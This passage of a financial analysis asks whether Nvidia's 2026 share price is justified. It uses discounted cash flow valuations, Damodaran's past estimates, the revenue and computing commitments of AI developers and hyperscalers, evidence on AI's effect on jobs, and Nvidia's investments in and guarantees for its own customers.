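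Nvidia's own record is little help in judging how likely a slump is, because its AI business has not yet been through a downturn. MarketBeat (2026) reported in May that Nvidia's revenue had grown for 14 quarters in a row, and it has grown for two more since. Its last quarterly fall was in 2022, before the AI boom began.

### Orders, supplies and product schedules

Nvidia's supporters reply that a slump isn't coming soon because customers have already committed. Ryuta Makino, an analyst at Gabelli Funds, said on November 12 that many of Nvidia's deals and supplies were "already locked up". Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, argued that a change of chief executive would not drive away customers who had waited in line for chips.

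Nvidia's product schedule supports its profits. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that hyperscalers had it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. An upgraded version, Vera Rubin Ultra, follows in 2027 and a new design, Feynman, in 2028. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's real protection against competitors is the software, systems and suppliers it has built around its chips, which a rival can't copy quickly. Yearly releases also give customers a reason to keep buying, though the chips they already own lose value sooner.

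Unmet demand also gives Nvidia some protection. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in fiscal 2028, while Nvidia now expects to deliver 75% growth. If both figures are right, orders could fall about 12% short of customers' forecasts before Nvidia missed its own. But buyers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need, and they can drop the excess once supply improves.

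AlphaSense also reports that the cloud industry's backlog had reached $2.5 trillion. This is the strongest number on Nvidia's side, but it counts what customers have agreed to buy from cloud companies rather than orders for Nvidia's chips. The backlog makes further chip orders likely as long as those customers can pay.

Nvidia's supply commitments, the amounts it has promised to pay suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Management is evidently confident that it can sell the products. In a slump, though, these commitments would make the damage worse. Making its products cost Nvidia about $29 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production costs, or a little under two years at the sales it forecasts for fiscal 2028. In the scenario in the table's last column, it would cover more than four years, and Nvidia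 would have to renegotiate, pay for parts it couldn't use, or sell them at a loss. The table leaves out such losses, but losing even a tenth of the $390 billion would wipe out one and a half quarters' operating income in that scenario.

So the orders and schedules make a collapse in 2027 unlikely, which counts against Galloway's shorter deadlines. They are much less reassuring about later years. Makino expected no harm to Nvidia's near-term results but worried about 2029 and 2030, when customers will be choosing what to buy after Feynman. Those years matter a lot to anyone buying the shares at $125.53, because even a profit of $17 a share in fiscal 2028 would be less than a seventh of that price.

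## The valuation case: what Nvidia must earn to be worth its price

Discounted cash flow is the standard way to judge what Nvidia's profits after fiscal 2028 are worth today. Galloway's colleague Aswath Damodaran is the method's best-known teacher and has publicly applied it to Nvidia since 2023. He thinks an excellent company can be a poor investment if the price is too high. In an interview published by excessreturnspod, *Full Transcript*, he called SpaceX "a great company, but at the wrong price", and for years he thought much the same of Nvidia. But *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* (Damodaran, 2025) argued that even a $4 trillion company could be a good buy, and in November 2026, after Nvidia's shares had fallen, he said he was ready to buy them again.

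### How discounted cash flow works

A company is worth the cash its owners can take out of it over its lifetime, with later cash counting for less than earlier cash. The calculation has five steps:

1. Forecast revenue for each of the next ten years or so.
2. Multiply it by the profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs and taxes.
3. Subtract reinvestment, the money the company must put back into the business in order to grow. The remainder is the cash flow.
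4. Discount each year's cash flow at the yearly return that investors require for the risk. At a discount rate of 9%, $109 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $237 due in ten years.
5. Add the terminal value, a single figure for all the cash that comes after the forecast ends. Analysts usually assume that this cash grows slowly forever.

With r as the discount rate, g as the growth rate after year ten and CF as cash flow, the formula is:

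Value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CF₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + TV/(1 + r)¹⁰

Terminal value (TV) = CF₁₁/(r − g)

Dividing the result by the number of shares gives a value per share. The growth rate g can't be higher than the growth rate of the whole economy, or the company would eventually outgrow the economy. The terminal value is very sensitive to the gap between r and g. With r at 9% and g at 4%, each dollar of cash in year eleven adds $20 to the terminal value. If r rises to 10%, that dollar adds less than $17.

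### Damodaran's valuations from 2023 to 2026

In *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, Damodaran (2026) recalls that he bought Nvidia in 2018 because he thought it was an undervalued chip company, not because of AI. By June 2023, excitement about ChatGPT had pushed the price up so far that he had to decide whether to sell.

For that decision, Damodaran (2023) forecast that revenue would grow about tenfold, to $267 billion in 2033. He set the operating margin at 40%, counting research as an investment rather than a running cost, and assumed that each dollar invested would bring in $1.15 of revenue. His discount rate started at 12.21%, the average for American chip companies, and gradually fell to 8.85%. The Irish Times (2023) reported that this valued the shares at about $240 each, when they were trading at $420. Nvidia later split each share into ten, so these figures equal $24 and $42 today.

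He also ran a simulation that varied the main assumptions. The market price was near the 95th percentile of the results, so he thought it could be right but probably wasn't. He sold half his shares and kept the rest in case Nvidia found another new market. In February 2024 he judged Nvidia the most overvalued of the seven leading technology companies and planned to halve his holding again, according to his NYU Stern slides, *The Seven Samurai*.

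In September 2024, Damodaran raised his estimate of Nvidia's value to $87 a share, against a price of $106. He explained that companies were building AI data centers much faster than he had expected and that Nvidia's margins looked higher and more durable. That December, Bloomberg's *Buy ‘Magnificent Seven’ on Corrections, NYU’s Damodaran Says* (2024) reported his advice to buy the seven companies, including Nvidia, when their prices dropped.

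He was much more pessimistic in November 2025, when Fortune quoted him calling the prices of companies like Nvidia "most irrational" because they required gross margins of 80% forever on revenue of a trillion dollars or more. He also thought investors were ignoring the risk of a "potentially catastrophic" crisis, which he considered perhaps more likely than at any time in 20 years. He sold his last Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, according to Prior (2026), in *NYU "Dean Of Valuation" Exits Nvidia (NASDAQ*. NYU Stern's *Faculty News* (2026) listed an article about the sale in late January 2026, so the August reports of his exit described an old decision.

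In his latest valuation, *The Cost of Human Frailty*, Damodaran (2026) asked whether the market had overreacted to Huang's resignation. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *市值崩了2万亿，英伟达(NVDA.US)到底了吗？* (2026), quoted him as valuing Nvidia at $4.8 trillion and saying he had placed an order to buy at about $140 a share. The shares closed at $125.53 the day after his post, so the order would have gone through if he left it in place.

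The table converts all figures to today's shares. The last row divides the company totals by about 24.2 billion shares, the number implied by Nvidia's October results.

| Date | Damodaran's value per share | Market price | Price compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $24 | $42 | 75% above |
| September 2024 | $87 | $106 | 22% above |
| November 2026 | about $198 | about $145 | 27% below |

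Damodaran became a buyer mainly because his estimate of Nvidia's value per share grew about eightfold in three and a half years. The price more than tripled over the same period, and even after the crash the shares cost far more than when he first called them overvalued.

### Were his growth forecasts too low?

The usual reply to Damodaran is that he underestimated Nvidia's growth, and the company's revenue so far supports this. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the University of Iowa (2025). In the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 it reached $294 billion, more than he had forecast for all of 2033. Some of his 2023 simulations put 2033 revenue above $600 billion, but Nvidia now expects about $741 billion in fiscal 2028.

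Damodaran's next forecast was also too low. His teaching slides projected that the AI chip market would grow from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2034, while Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60%. That would give Nvidia $300 billion of AI chip revenue in 2034. In the October quarter, its data center business, which also sells some other equipment, was already bringing in revenue at a rate of $430 billion a year.

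Analysts who valued Nvidia more highly didn't foresee this growth either. Colello (2023), in *Nvidia Upgraded But Shares Now Overvalued*, valued the shares for Morningstar at $300 before the split, a quarter more than Damodaran did. He projected revenue growth of 23% a year through fiscal 2028, which would take it from about $27 billion to roughly $76 billion, around a tenth of what Nvidia now forecasts. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia*, put the value at $130 in January 2025. Anyone who bought at that price that month had roughly broken even by December 7, 2026, although Nvidia's revenue had more than tripled.

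Damodaran's misses are a good reason to doubt his early valuations, but they don't discredit the method, which would have produced a much higher value with accurate revenue forecasts. They also don't show that his current $4.8 trillion valuation is too low, because forecasting a boom's growth is a different problem from judging how much of the new revenue will last.

### Working backwards from the price

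Instead of forecasting revenue and calculating a value, an investor can start with the price and calculate the revenue it requires. Damodaran did this in December 2025. For a company that has finished its rapid growth, his figures follow from this formula:

Revenue needed = market capitalization × (r − g) ÷ [margin × (1 + g) × (1 − g/ROE)]

ROE is return on equity, the yearly profit on each dollar of shareholders' capital, and the last bracket is the share of profit left after reinvestment. He used a margin of 53%, an ROE of 64% and growth of 4%. His NYU Stern slides, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, give a discount rate of 9%. With these inputs, a $5 trillion company needs $483 billion of revenue immediately. If investors have to wait five years and receive 2% of the company's value in cash each year, it needs $678 billion. If they have to wait ten years, it needs about $950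 billion, close to the $1 trillion in his November warning.

Nvidia was worth $4.3 trillion at the time, and Galloway calculated that it would need $590 billion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify that valuation. He thought this was plausible but not probable, because competition would squeeze both growth and margins. Nvidia now expects to pass $590 billion in fiscal 2028. But Galloway's formula also requires revenue to keep growing after that, so a brief peak at $741 billion wouldn't be enough.

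The same method can test the October 2026 high of $243.40, when the company was worth about $5.9 trillion. Suppose that:

- revenue starts at $424 billion, the likely total for fiscal 2027
- Nvidia keeps 50% of revenue as profit, a little less than in the October quarter
- it reinvests a tenth of its profit
- the discount rate is 9%, and growth after year ten is 4%.

To justify the October price, Nvidia's revenue would then have to grow 9% a year for ten years, to about $1 trillion in fiscal 2037, with a profit of $500 billion.

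This is easy to check because growth of 9% and a discount rate of 9% cancel out. Cash flow in fiscal 2027 is $191 billion (424 × 0.5 × 0.9), so each of the next ten years' cash flows is also worth $191 billion today, for a total of $1.9 trillion. The terminal value is worth 20.8 times $191 billion (1.04 ÷ 0.05), or $4.0 trillion. Together they come to $5.9 trillion, or $243 a share.

Most of the increase to $1 trillion of revenue may come soon, which would make that figure less far-fetched than it sounds for a company that had $27 billion a few years ago. If Nvidia reaches $741 billion in fiscal 2028 with the same margin, growth of just 2.2% a year over the following nine years would justify the October price. To justify the December 7 price of $131.40, revenue would only have to grow 1.2% a year from $424 billion, to about $475 billion. That price would also be justified if revenue reached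 $1 trillion but the margin fell to 27%.

### What would cut the value by 70%

The next table starts from the October calculation and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. Changes to the margin and the discount rate take effect immediately and last forever.

| Assumption changed | Value per share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $243 | none |
| Revenue doesn't grow for ten years | $120 | −51% |
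| Revenue shrinks 6.5% a year for ten years | $73 | −70% |
| Margin of 40% | $194 | −20% |
| Margin of 15% | $73 | −70% |
| Discount rate of 11% | $169 | −30% |
| Discount rate of 19% | $73 | −70% |
| No growth, margin of 40% and discount rate of 11% | $70 | −71% |

No single change that cuts the value by 70% looks likely. A discount rate of 19% is the least realistic, since the 90th percentile for companies worldwide was 15% in Damodaran's 2023 figures. A margin of 15% would mean Nvidia had lost nearly all its power to charge more than its rivals. Revenue shrinking 6.5% a year is easier to imagine, but it would still be a very long decline, leaving revenue at about $217 billion in fiscal 2037, roughly the same as in fiscal 2026.

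The combination in the last row is more worrying because each of the three changes is fairly moderate and they would tend to happen together. If customers switched to cheaper chips, Nvidia would sell less, earn less on each sale and look riskier to investors. Tully (2026) similarly argued in *Jensen Huang's downfall cut Nvidia's P/E by a third* that losing Huang, who had kept Nvidia's chips from becoming a commodity, could justify the whole $2 trillion loss in market capitalization. In this calculation, a permanent drop in the margin from 50% to 33% would be enough. Competition could have the same effect even with Huang back in charge.

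The valuations in the table also depend on Nvidia lasting forever, and about two-thirds of the October value comes from after year ten. In May 2026 Damodaran told Galloway's podcast that AI made "forever" harder to assume for any technology company, and that analysts might count only an extra five or ten years instead (transcript in StationLM's *The AI Boom Is Headed For A Reckoning*, 2026). Counting ten extra years and nothing afterwards would reduce the October value from $243 to about $140. Counting nothing after year ten would reduce it by 68%, even if Nvidia met every forecast until then.

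### Value and price

A temporary slump reduces Nvidia's value only slightly in these calculations. Each of the first ten years contributes about 3% of the October value, so two years without any cash flow would reduce it by 6% or 7% if business then recovered completely. The share price could fall much further, because investors don't know during a slump whether it is temporary.

Damodaran also distinguishes value from price. He says value comes from cash flows, growth and risk, while supply and demand set the price and are strongly influenced by mood and momentum. When Nvidia beat forecasts in August 2024, its shares fell 8%. In November 2026, the month Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled, the shares lost 26% through the 28th, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

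Discounted cash flow therefore can't predict whether, when or how far a price will fall. In 2023 Nvidia's stock traded 75% above Damodaran's estimate of its value, and it kept rising for years. Prices can also drop well below value, as he thinks they did in November 2026. His prediction of a "painful" correction in the May podcast was a judgment about how investors would react to disappointing AI companies, which he couldn't have calculated from Nvidia's cash flows. For the same reason, no valuation of Nvidia can support Galloway's 24-month deadline.

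Investors who value companies in a promising market one at a time can also make forecasts that are each plausible but add up to more revenue than the market can provide. Damodaran calls this the "big market delusion." His teaching slides assume that about 20% of spending on AI products and services goes to infrastructure. At that rate, Nvidia could have $1 trillion of AI revenue in fiscal 2037 only if customers spent at least $5 trillion on AI products and services that year, or over $8 trillion if Nvidia had 60% of the chip market.

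## Whether the buyers of AI chips earn enough to keep buying

Nvidia's revenue begins with the people and companies that pay to use AI. They pay AI developers such as OpenAI, the developers pay cloud companies for computing, and the cloud companies pay Nvidia for chips. Some customers pay a cloud company directly, as when an office buys an AI assistant from Microsoft. Chip purchases can last only if each buyer earns more from AI than it spends on it. For now, investors, lenders and the cloud companies' older businesses are covering the shortfall.

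### What customers pay AI developers

The two largest independent developers are OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which went public in November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue, as a yearly rate | about $50 billion (end of November 2026) | $68 billion (July to September 2026, times four) |
| A year earlier | about $13 billion | about $6 billion |
| Recent growth | none in two months | 47% in one quarter |
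| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, it was about 20% below the company's internal target, so the target must have been a little over $60 billion. The figure is also a loose measure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

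Two flat months don't show that demand for AI has stalled. OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, and its newest model disappointed customers just as Google and Anthropic were offering strong alternatives. Nvidia loses little when a customer moves from OpenAI to another developer that rents Nvidia's chips, but it loses more when the customer moves to Google, which runs its models mainly on chips it designs itself.

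Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its securities filings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter. It had been $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to about 47%. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.9 billion to about $5.4 billion, partly because price cuts and discounts cost the company $600 million.

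OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year, roughly six times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's data center business alone brings in $430 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. The two developers therefore take in about 27 cents for every dollar that Nvidia's customers spend on its data center equipment. Google, Microsoft and others sell AI too, so the ratio for the whole industry is higher, but these companies don't publish comparable totals.

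### What developers pay for computing

A developer can keep renting chips if its revenue covers its computing bill and other costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 67 cents for each dollar of infrastructure costs in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit that quarter but returned to a loss in the next. It blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term agreements, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

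MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term contracts commit it to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of that by September 2027 and another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year over the later period. To earn $2.08 for each dollar it pays then, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of about $240 billion, three and a half times its current rate. It would reach that within a year if it kept growing at its recent pace, but it warned investors that it did not expect to keep growing at comparable rates and might not grow at all.

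Anthropic can't easily back out of its contracts. Tully counts seven, worth $630 billion, and 70% of that value is non-cancellable. That protects the cloud companies, and indirectly Nvidia, as long as Anthropic has money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised $81 billion from its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in its history.

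OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Forlini, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. It was also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its asking valuation. Its purchases of computing therefore depend partly on investors' confidence in AI. If AI shares fell enough to scare those investors, OpenAI would have to cut its spending on computing even if its customers were satisfied.

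### How the hyperscalers pay for chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have much more money than the developers, and they are spending most of it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Eisman's estimate for 2025 and compares them with American GDP of roughly $29, $31, $32 and $34 trillion in the four years it covers.

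| Year | Capital spending by the four | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | about $450 billion | 1.5% |
| 2026, companies' forecasts | $720 billion to $740 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's forecast | about $1 trillion | 2.9% |

Eisman's number may be slightly high. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the companies spent $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $457 billion a year, and they were spending at a lower rate in the first half. The 2026 total is higher if it includes finance leases and customer prepayments. FactSet, a financial data company, estimated that broader total at nearly $800 billion in July, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

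By this count, spending has passed the 2% of GDP that Azhar and Warren named as a warning sign. The comparison is rough because the total includes the four companies' spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but omits spending by Oracle, the neoclouds and the AI developers themselves.

Another of their warning signs, companies' own cash covering less than a quarter of the spending, is still a long way off. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. As a group, they could have paid for all their capital spending without borrowing. But in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. If capital spending rises by about $270 billion in 2027, $62 billion would cover less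 than a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from higher operating cash flow, savings or borrowing.

The four companies are already borrowing heavily. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) puts their borrowing since 2024 at about $500 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for bonds they and Oracle issued in 2026, equal to 31% to 41% of the four companies' capital spending. This borrowing means that they can no longer buy chips, pay dividends, buy back shares and invest in AI developers with their own cash alone. The percentages don't show how much of the chip spending was paid for with debt, because the companies don't assign each borrowed dollar to a particular purchase.

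The Federal Reserve uses a wider measure that includes smaller borrowers. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing grew from under 6% to about 31% of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside finance (樊, *美联储重磅报告*, 2026). Large technology companies have another $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, 2026). More than $1 trillion of that is for leases that haven't started, and the rest is guarantees and purchase contracts. By comparison, the seven companies in the Fed's analysis had a little over $800 billion of ordinary debt in mid-2026 (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

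The hyperscalers' best argument for more spending is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

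But the older businesses that pay for much of the construction are growing more slowly. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Alphabet's shares then fell almost 13% in a day. Amazon's advertising revenue also disappointed analysts. Meta has no large cloud business to rent out computing capacity, and it expects its AI product Muse to become profitable only after it has cut the running costs by more than 90%. These companies can afford another year of heavy spending, but it is harder to predict whether their shareholders will let them, because a board may decide to wait after a 13% drop in its shares.

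Nvidia also needs customers other than the hyperscalers to keep buying, because the hyperscalers account for about half its revenue. If the hyperscalers' purchases rose 37% in 2027, in line with a rise in their capital spending to $1 trillion, Nvidia's other customers would have to more than double theirs for it to reach its forecast of 75% growth. Those customers include neoclouds and AI developers, which have less cash than the hyperscalers and pay more to borrow.

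### What $100 billion of chips has to earn

A cloud company that spends $100 billion on AI chips has to earn the money back before they wear out or become too outdated to rent. Accountants depreciate the chips, which means spreading their cost over their expected life. That comes to $25 billion a year over four years, or $16.7 billion a year over six. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. If they last only four, Alphabet is overstating its profit by $8.3 billion a year for the first four years on every $100 billion of equipment, and will have to record the loss later.

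Depreciation only returns the original money. If investors also want 10% a year, the yearly income needed after running costs is:

Income = cost × 0.10 ÷ [1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ], where n is the chips' life in years.

The table traces the sum back to the people who use AI. It assumes that the cloud company spends 40% of its revenue on electricity, buildings and staff, an invented but plausible share. It also assumes that the company rents all the chips to AI developers, and that these developers need $2.08 of revenue for each dollar they spend on computing, as Anthropic earned in its profitable quarter.

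| Life of the chips | Income needed after running costs | Revenue the cloud company needs | Revenue AI developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $31.5 billion a year | $52.6 billion a year | $109 billion a year |
| 5 years | $26.4 billion a year | $44.0 billion a year | $91 billion a year |
| 6 years | $23.0 billion a year | $38.3 billion a year | $80 billion a year |

For every $100 billion spent on chips, AI users must pay roughly $80 billion to $110 billion a year until the chips are retired. This assumes that a chip's rent stays constant, which is optimistic because Nvidia releases a better chip each year. If rents fall 20% a year, then in their first year, chips that last five years must earn $37.7 billion after running costs, instead of $26.4 billion.

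Some evidence suggests that older chips are holding their value for now. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter at prices well above its long-term rates, and when customers will pay that much, a cloud company can rent out almost any working chip. But we can't infer from high rents during a shortage what a five-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

The sums are much larger for Nvidia's sales. If its data center revenue stays at $430 billion a year and the equipment lasts five years, each year's purchases require about $390 billion in yearly revenue from AI users. Once five years' worth of equipment is in use, the required revenue is almost $2 trillion a year. Nvidia's sales would equal about 22% of that spending on AI, close to the 20% that Damodaran assumes for all infrastructure. If Nvidia meets its fiscal 2028 forecast and then holds sales at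 that level, the required revenue rises above $3 trillion a year.

The hyperscalers don't need rental income from some of these chips, because they use them to improve search results, choose advertisements and run their own software. If those uses account for half of the chips, AI developers would need about $1 trillion a year in revenue by around 2031, which means growing from $118 billion by about 53% a year for five years. If the hyperscalers had to rent out all of the chips, that growth rate would have to be 76%.

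Both rates are far below what the developers achieved in the past year, so they could pay the bill. But they have little room for several slow years, and OpenAI has just had two slow months. Galloway's $1 trillion therefore looks like a reasonable estimate of what the industry needs, but his two-year deadline is too strict, because the revenue has to arrive while the chips still work, and most of the chips in this calculation haven't been made yet.

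### Has the revenue required layoffs?

Galloway argues that AI can't bring in this much money without eliminating millions of jobs. The past year is a partial test of that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic added about $100 billion of yearly revenue. At his rate of one job per $100,000 of revenue, that should have eliminated a million jobs, or about 0.6% of the 155 million American workers he counts.

The national figures show no sign of this. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But the same report said employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, after a gain of 144,000 in October, and James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, said unemployment had fallen mostly because people had left the workforce. National totals also can't isolate AI's effect, since gains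 elsewhere could offset a few hundred thousand lost jobs, and many of the developers' customers are outside the United States.

Studies that compare workers more and less exposed to AI can detect smaller effects. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time.

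The best evidence for Galloway's worry comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The study controlled for shocks that hit whole companies, but some of the decline may still reflect the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which had drawn many young people into technology. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline is modest, at around 300,000 jobs if a fifth of the roughly 12 million employed Americans of that age work in the most exposed occupations. It also came mostly through reduced hiring, which fits Galloway's earlier idea of "Corporate Ozempic" better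 than his newer one of labor chaos.

Companies expect larger job losses, but still far fewer than Galloway's argument requires. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. A 0.7% cut among 155 million American workers would be about 1.1 million jobs, compared with 5 to 7 million in Galloway's lower estimate.

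AI revenue has therefore grown about sixfold without the layoffs Galloway thinks it needs. That weakens his premise, but revenue of $100 billion is only a tenth of the $1 trillion he was writing about. Customers can take the first $100 billion from software budgets, research funds and money they would otherwise have spent on new hires, but they may have more trouble finding the next $900 billion.

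Without layoffs, workers would have to become productive enough to justify the cost. Spread over the 75 million workers Galloway considers vulnerable, $1 trillion comes to about $13,300 each, or 13% of a $100,000 salary. If employers are to keep half the benefit, AI has to make each worker about 27% more productive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a 15% gain among 5,172 customer support agents at one company, which introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The least experienced agents gained the most. A 15% gain would cover the $13,300 but leave the employer almost nothing, and customer support suits AI unusually well.

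The Danish workers' 3% would be worth $225 billion a year across the same 75 million people. Half of that is $113 billion, about what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in worldwide. The chatbots of 2024 were much less capable than today's agents, so current savings are probably larger. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over three years. If they are right about both productivity and jobs, AI will cause few layoffs and save too little to pay for the chips, which is the outcome Galloway predicts. They may well be too pessimistic. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, after the survey came out, and the number of companies paying it over $100,000 a year grew from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

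## How much of Nvidia's demand Nvidia paid for itself

Some of the money that neoclouds and AI developers spend on chips comes from Nvidia, which has bought shares in its customers, promised to rent computing capacity from them and guaranteed their rent. If a customer can afford an order only with Nvidia's help, that order is weak evidence of demand, because the customer may not order again once the help stops.

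### When a supplier invests in its customer

Suppose a chip supplier invests $10 billion in a young cloud company, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, about the same share of the price as Nvidia's direct costs. Ignoring tax, the supplier's accounts change like this:

| Event | Change in cash since the start | Value of the shares it owns | Profit so far |
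|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier invests | −$10 billion | $10 billion | none |
| The customer buys the chips | −$2.5 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| The customer fails | −$2.5 billion | nothing | −$2.5 billion |

The supplier records $10 billion of revenue when it delivers the chips, which is normally legal because the customer did buy them. It also lists the shares on its balance sheet as a $10 billion asset. But in effect it has only swapped chips for shares. If the customer fails, the supplier loses what it spent on making the chips, though the revenue stays in its past results.

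Investors who follow Nvidia's adjusted profit can easily overlook such a write-off, because that figure includes the profit on the sale but leaves out investment gains and losses.

Losing the customer's future orders would cost shareholders much more. If investors expected the customer to buy $10 billion of chips every year, and valued the $7.5 billion of yearly profit at 20 times that amount, the customer's failure would remove $150 billion of market capitalization, or 60 times the cash loss.

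A supplier that guarantees a customer's loan or lease pays only if the customer can't. The guarantee lets the customer borrow or rent more than it could alone. This raises the supplier's revenue, just as an investment would, but hardly changes its balance sheet unless the customer defaults.

Nvidia's funding of its own customers is not improper in itself. Tully (2025), in *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*, compares it to carmakers' loans to car buyers, which work well as long as people want the cars. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, was more critical. He told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here."

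### Stakes, rental promises and guarantees

Nvidia's best-known deals date from 2025. It put $250 million into CoreWeave's stock market listing and owned more than 6% of the company. In September it also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't rent to anyone else. Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, compared the agreement to "cosigning on a loan."

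That same month Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in ten installments. For each $10 billion from Nvidia, OpenAI would find another $40 billion, and about $30 billion of that $50 billion would go on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can't have carried out the plan in full by July 2026, because all its stakes in other companies were then worth a total of $99 billion and it had promised only $25 billion more.

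The investments still grew very quickly. Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of its annual report. In the next six months, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025.

Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended July 26. The guarantee figures are as of October 25.

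| Arrangement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares in other companies, at current value | $99 billion |
| Further share purchases promised | $25 billion |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion |
| Data center leases that Nvidia expects to hand to other companies | $20 billion |
| Guarantees | up to $118 billion |
| Total | up to $298 billion |

With the $36 billion, Nvidia extends the CoreWeave idea to other neoclouds. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The neocloud can rent that capacity to another customer instead whenever one offers a better price. Nvidia's obligation then shrinks, and in some cases Nvidia receives a share of the neocloud's revenue. So Nvidia pays mainly when demand is weak, which is also when its own sales would be falling.

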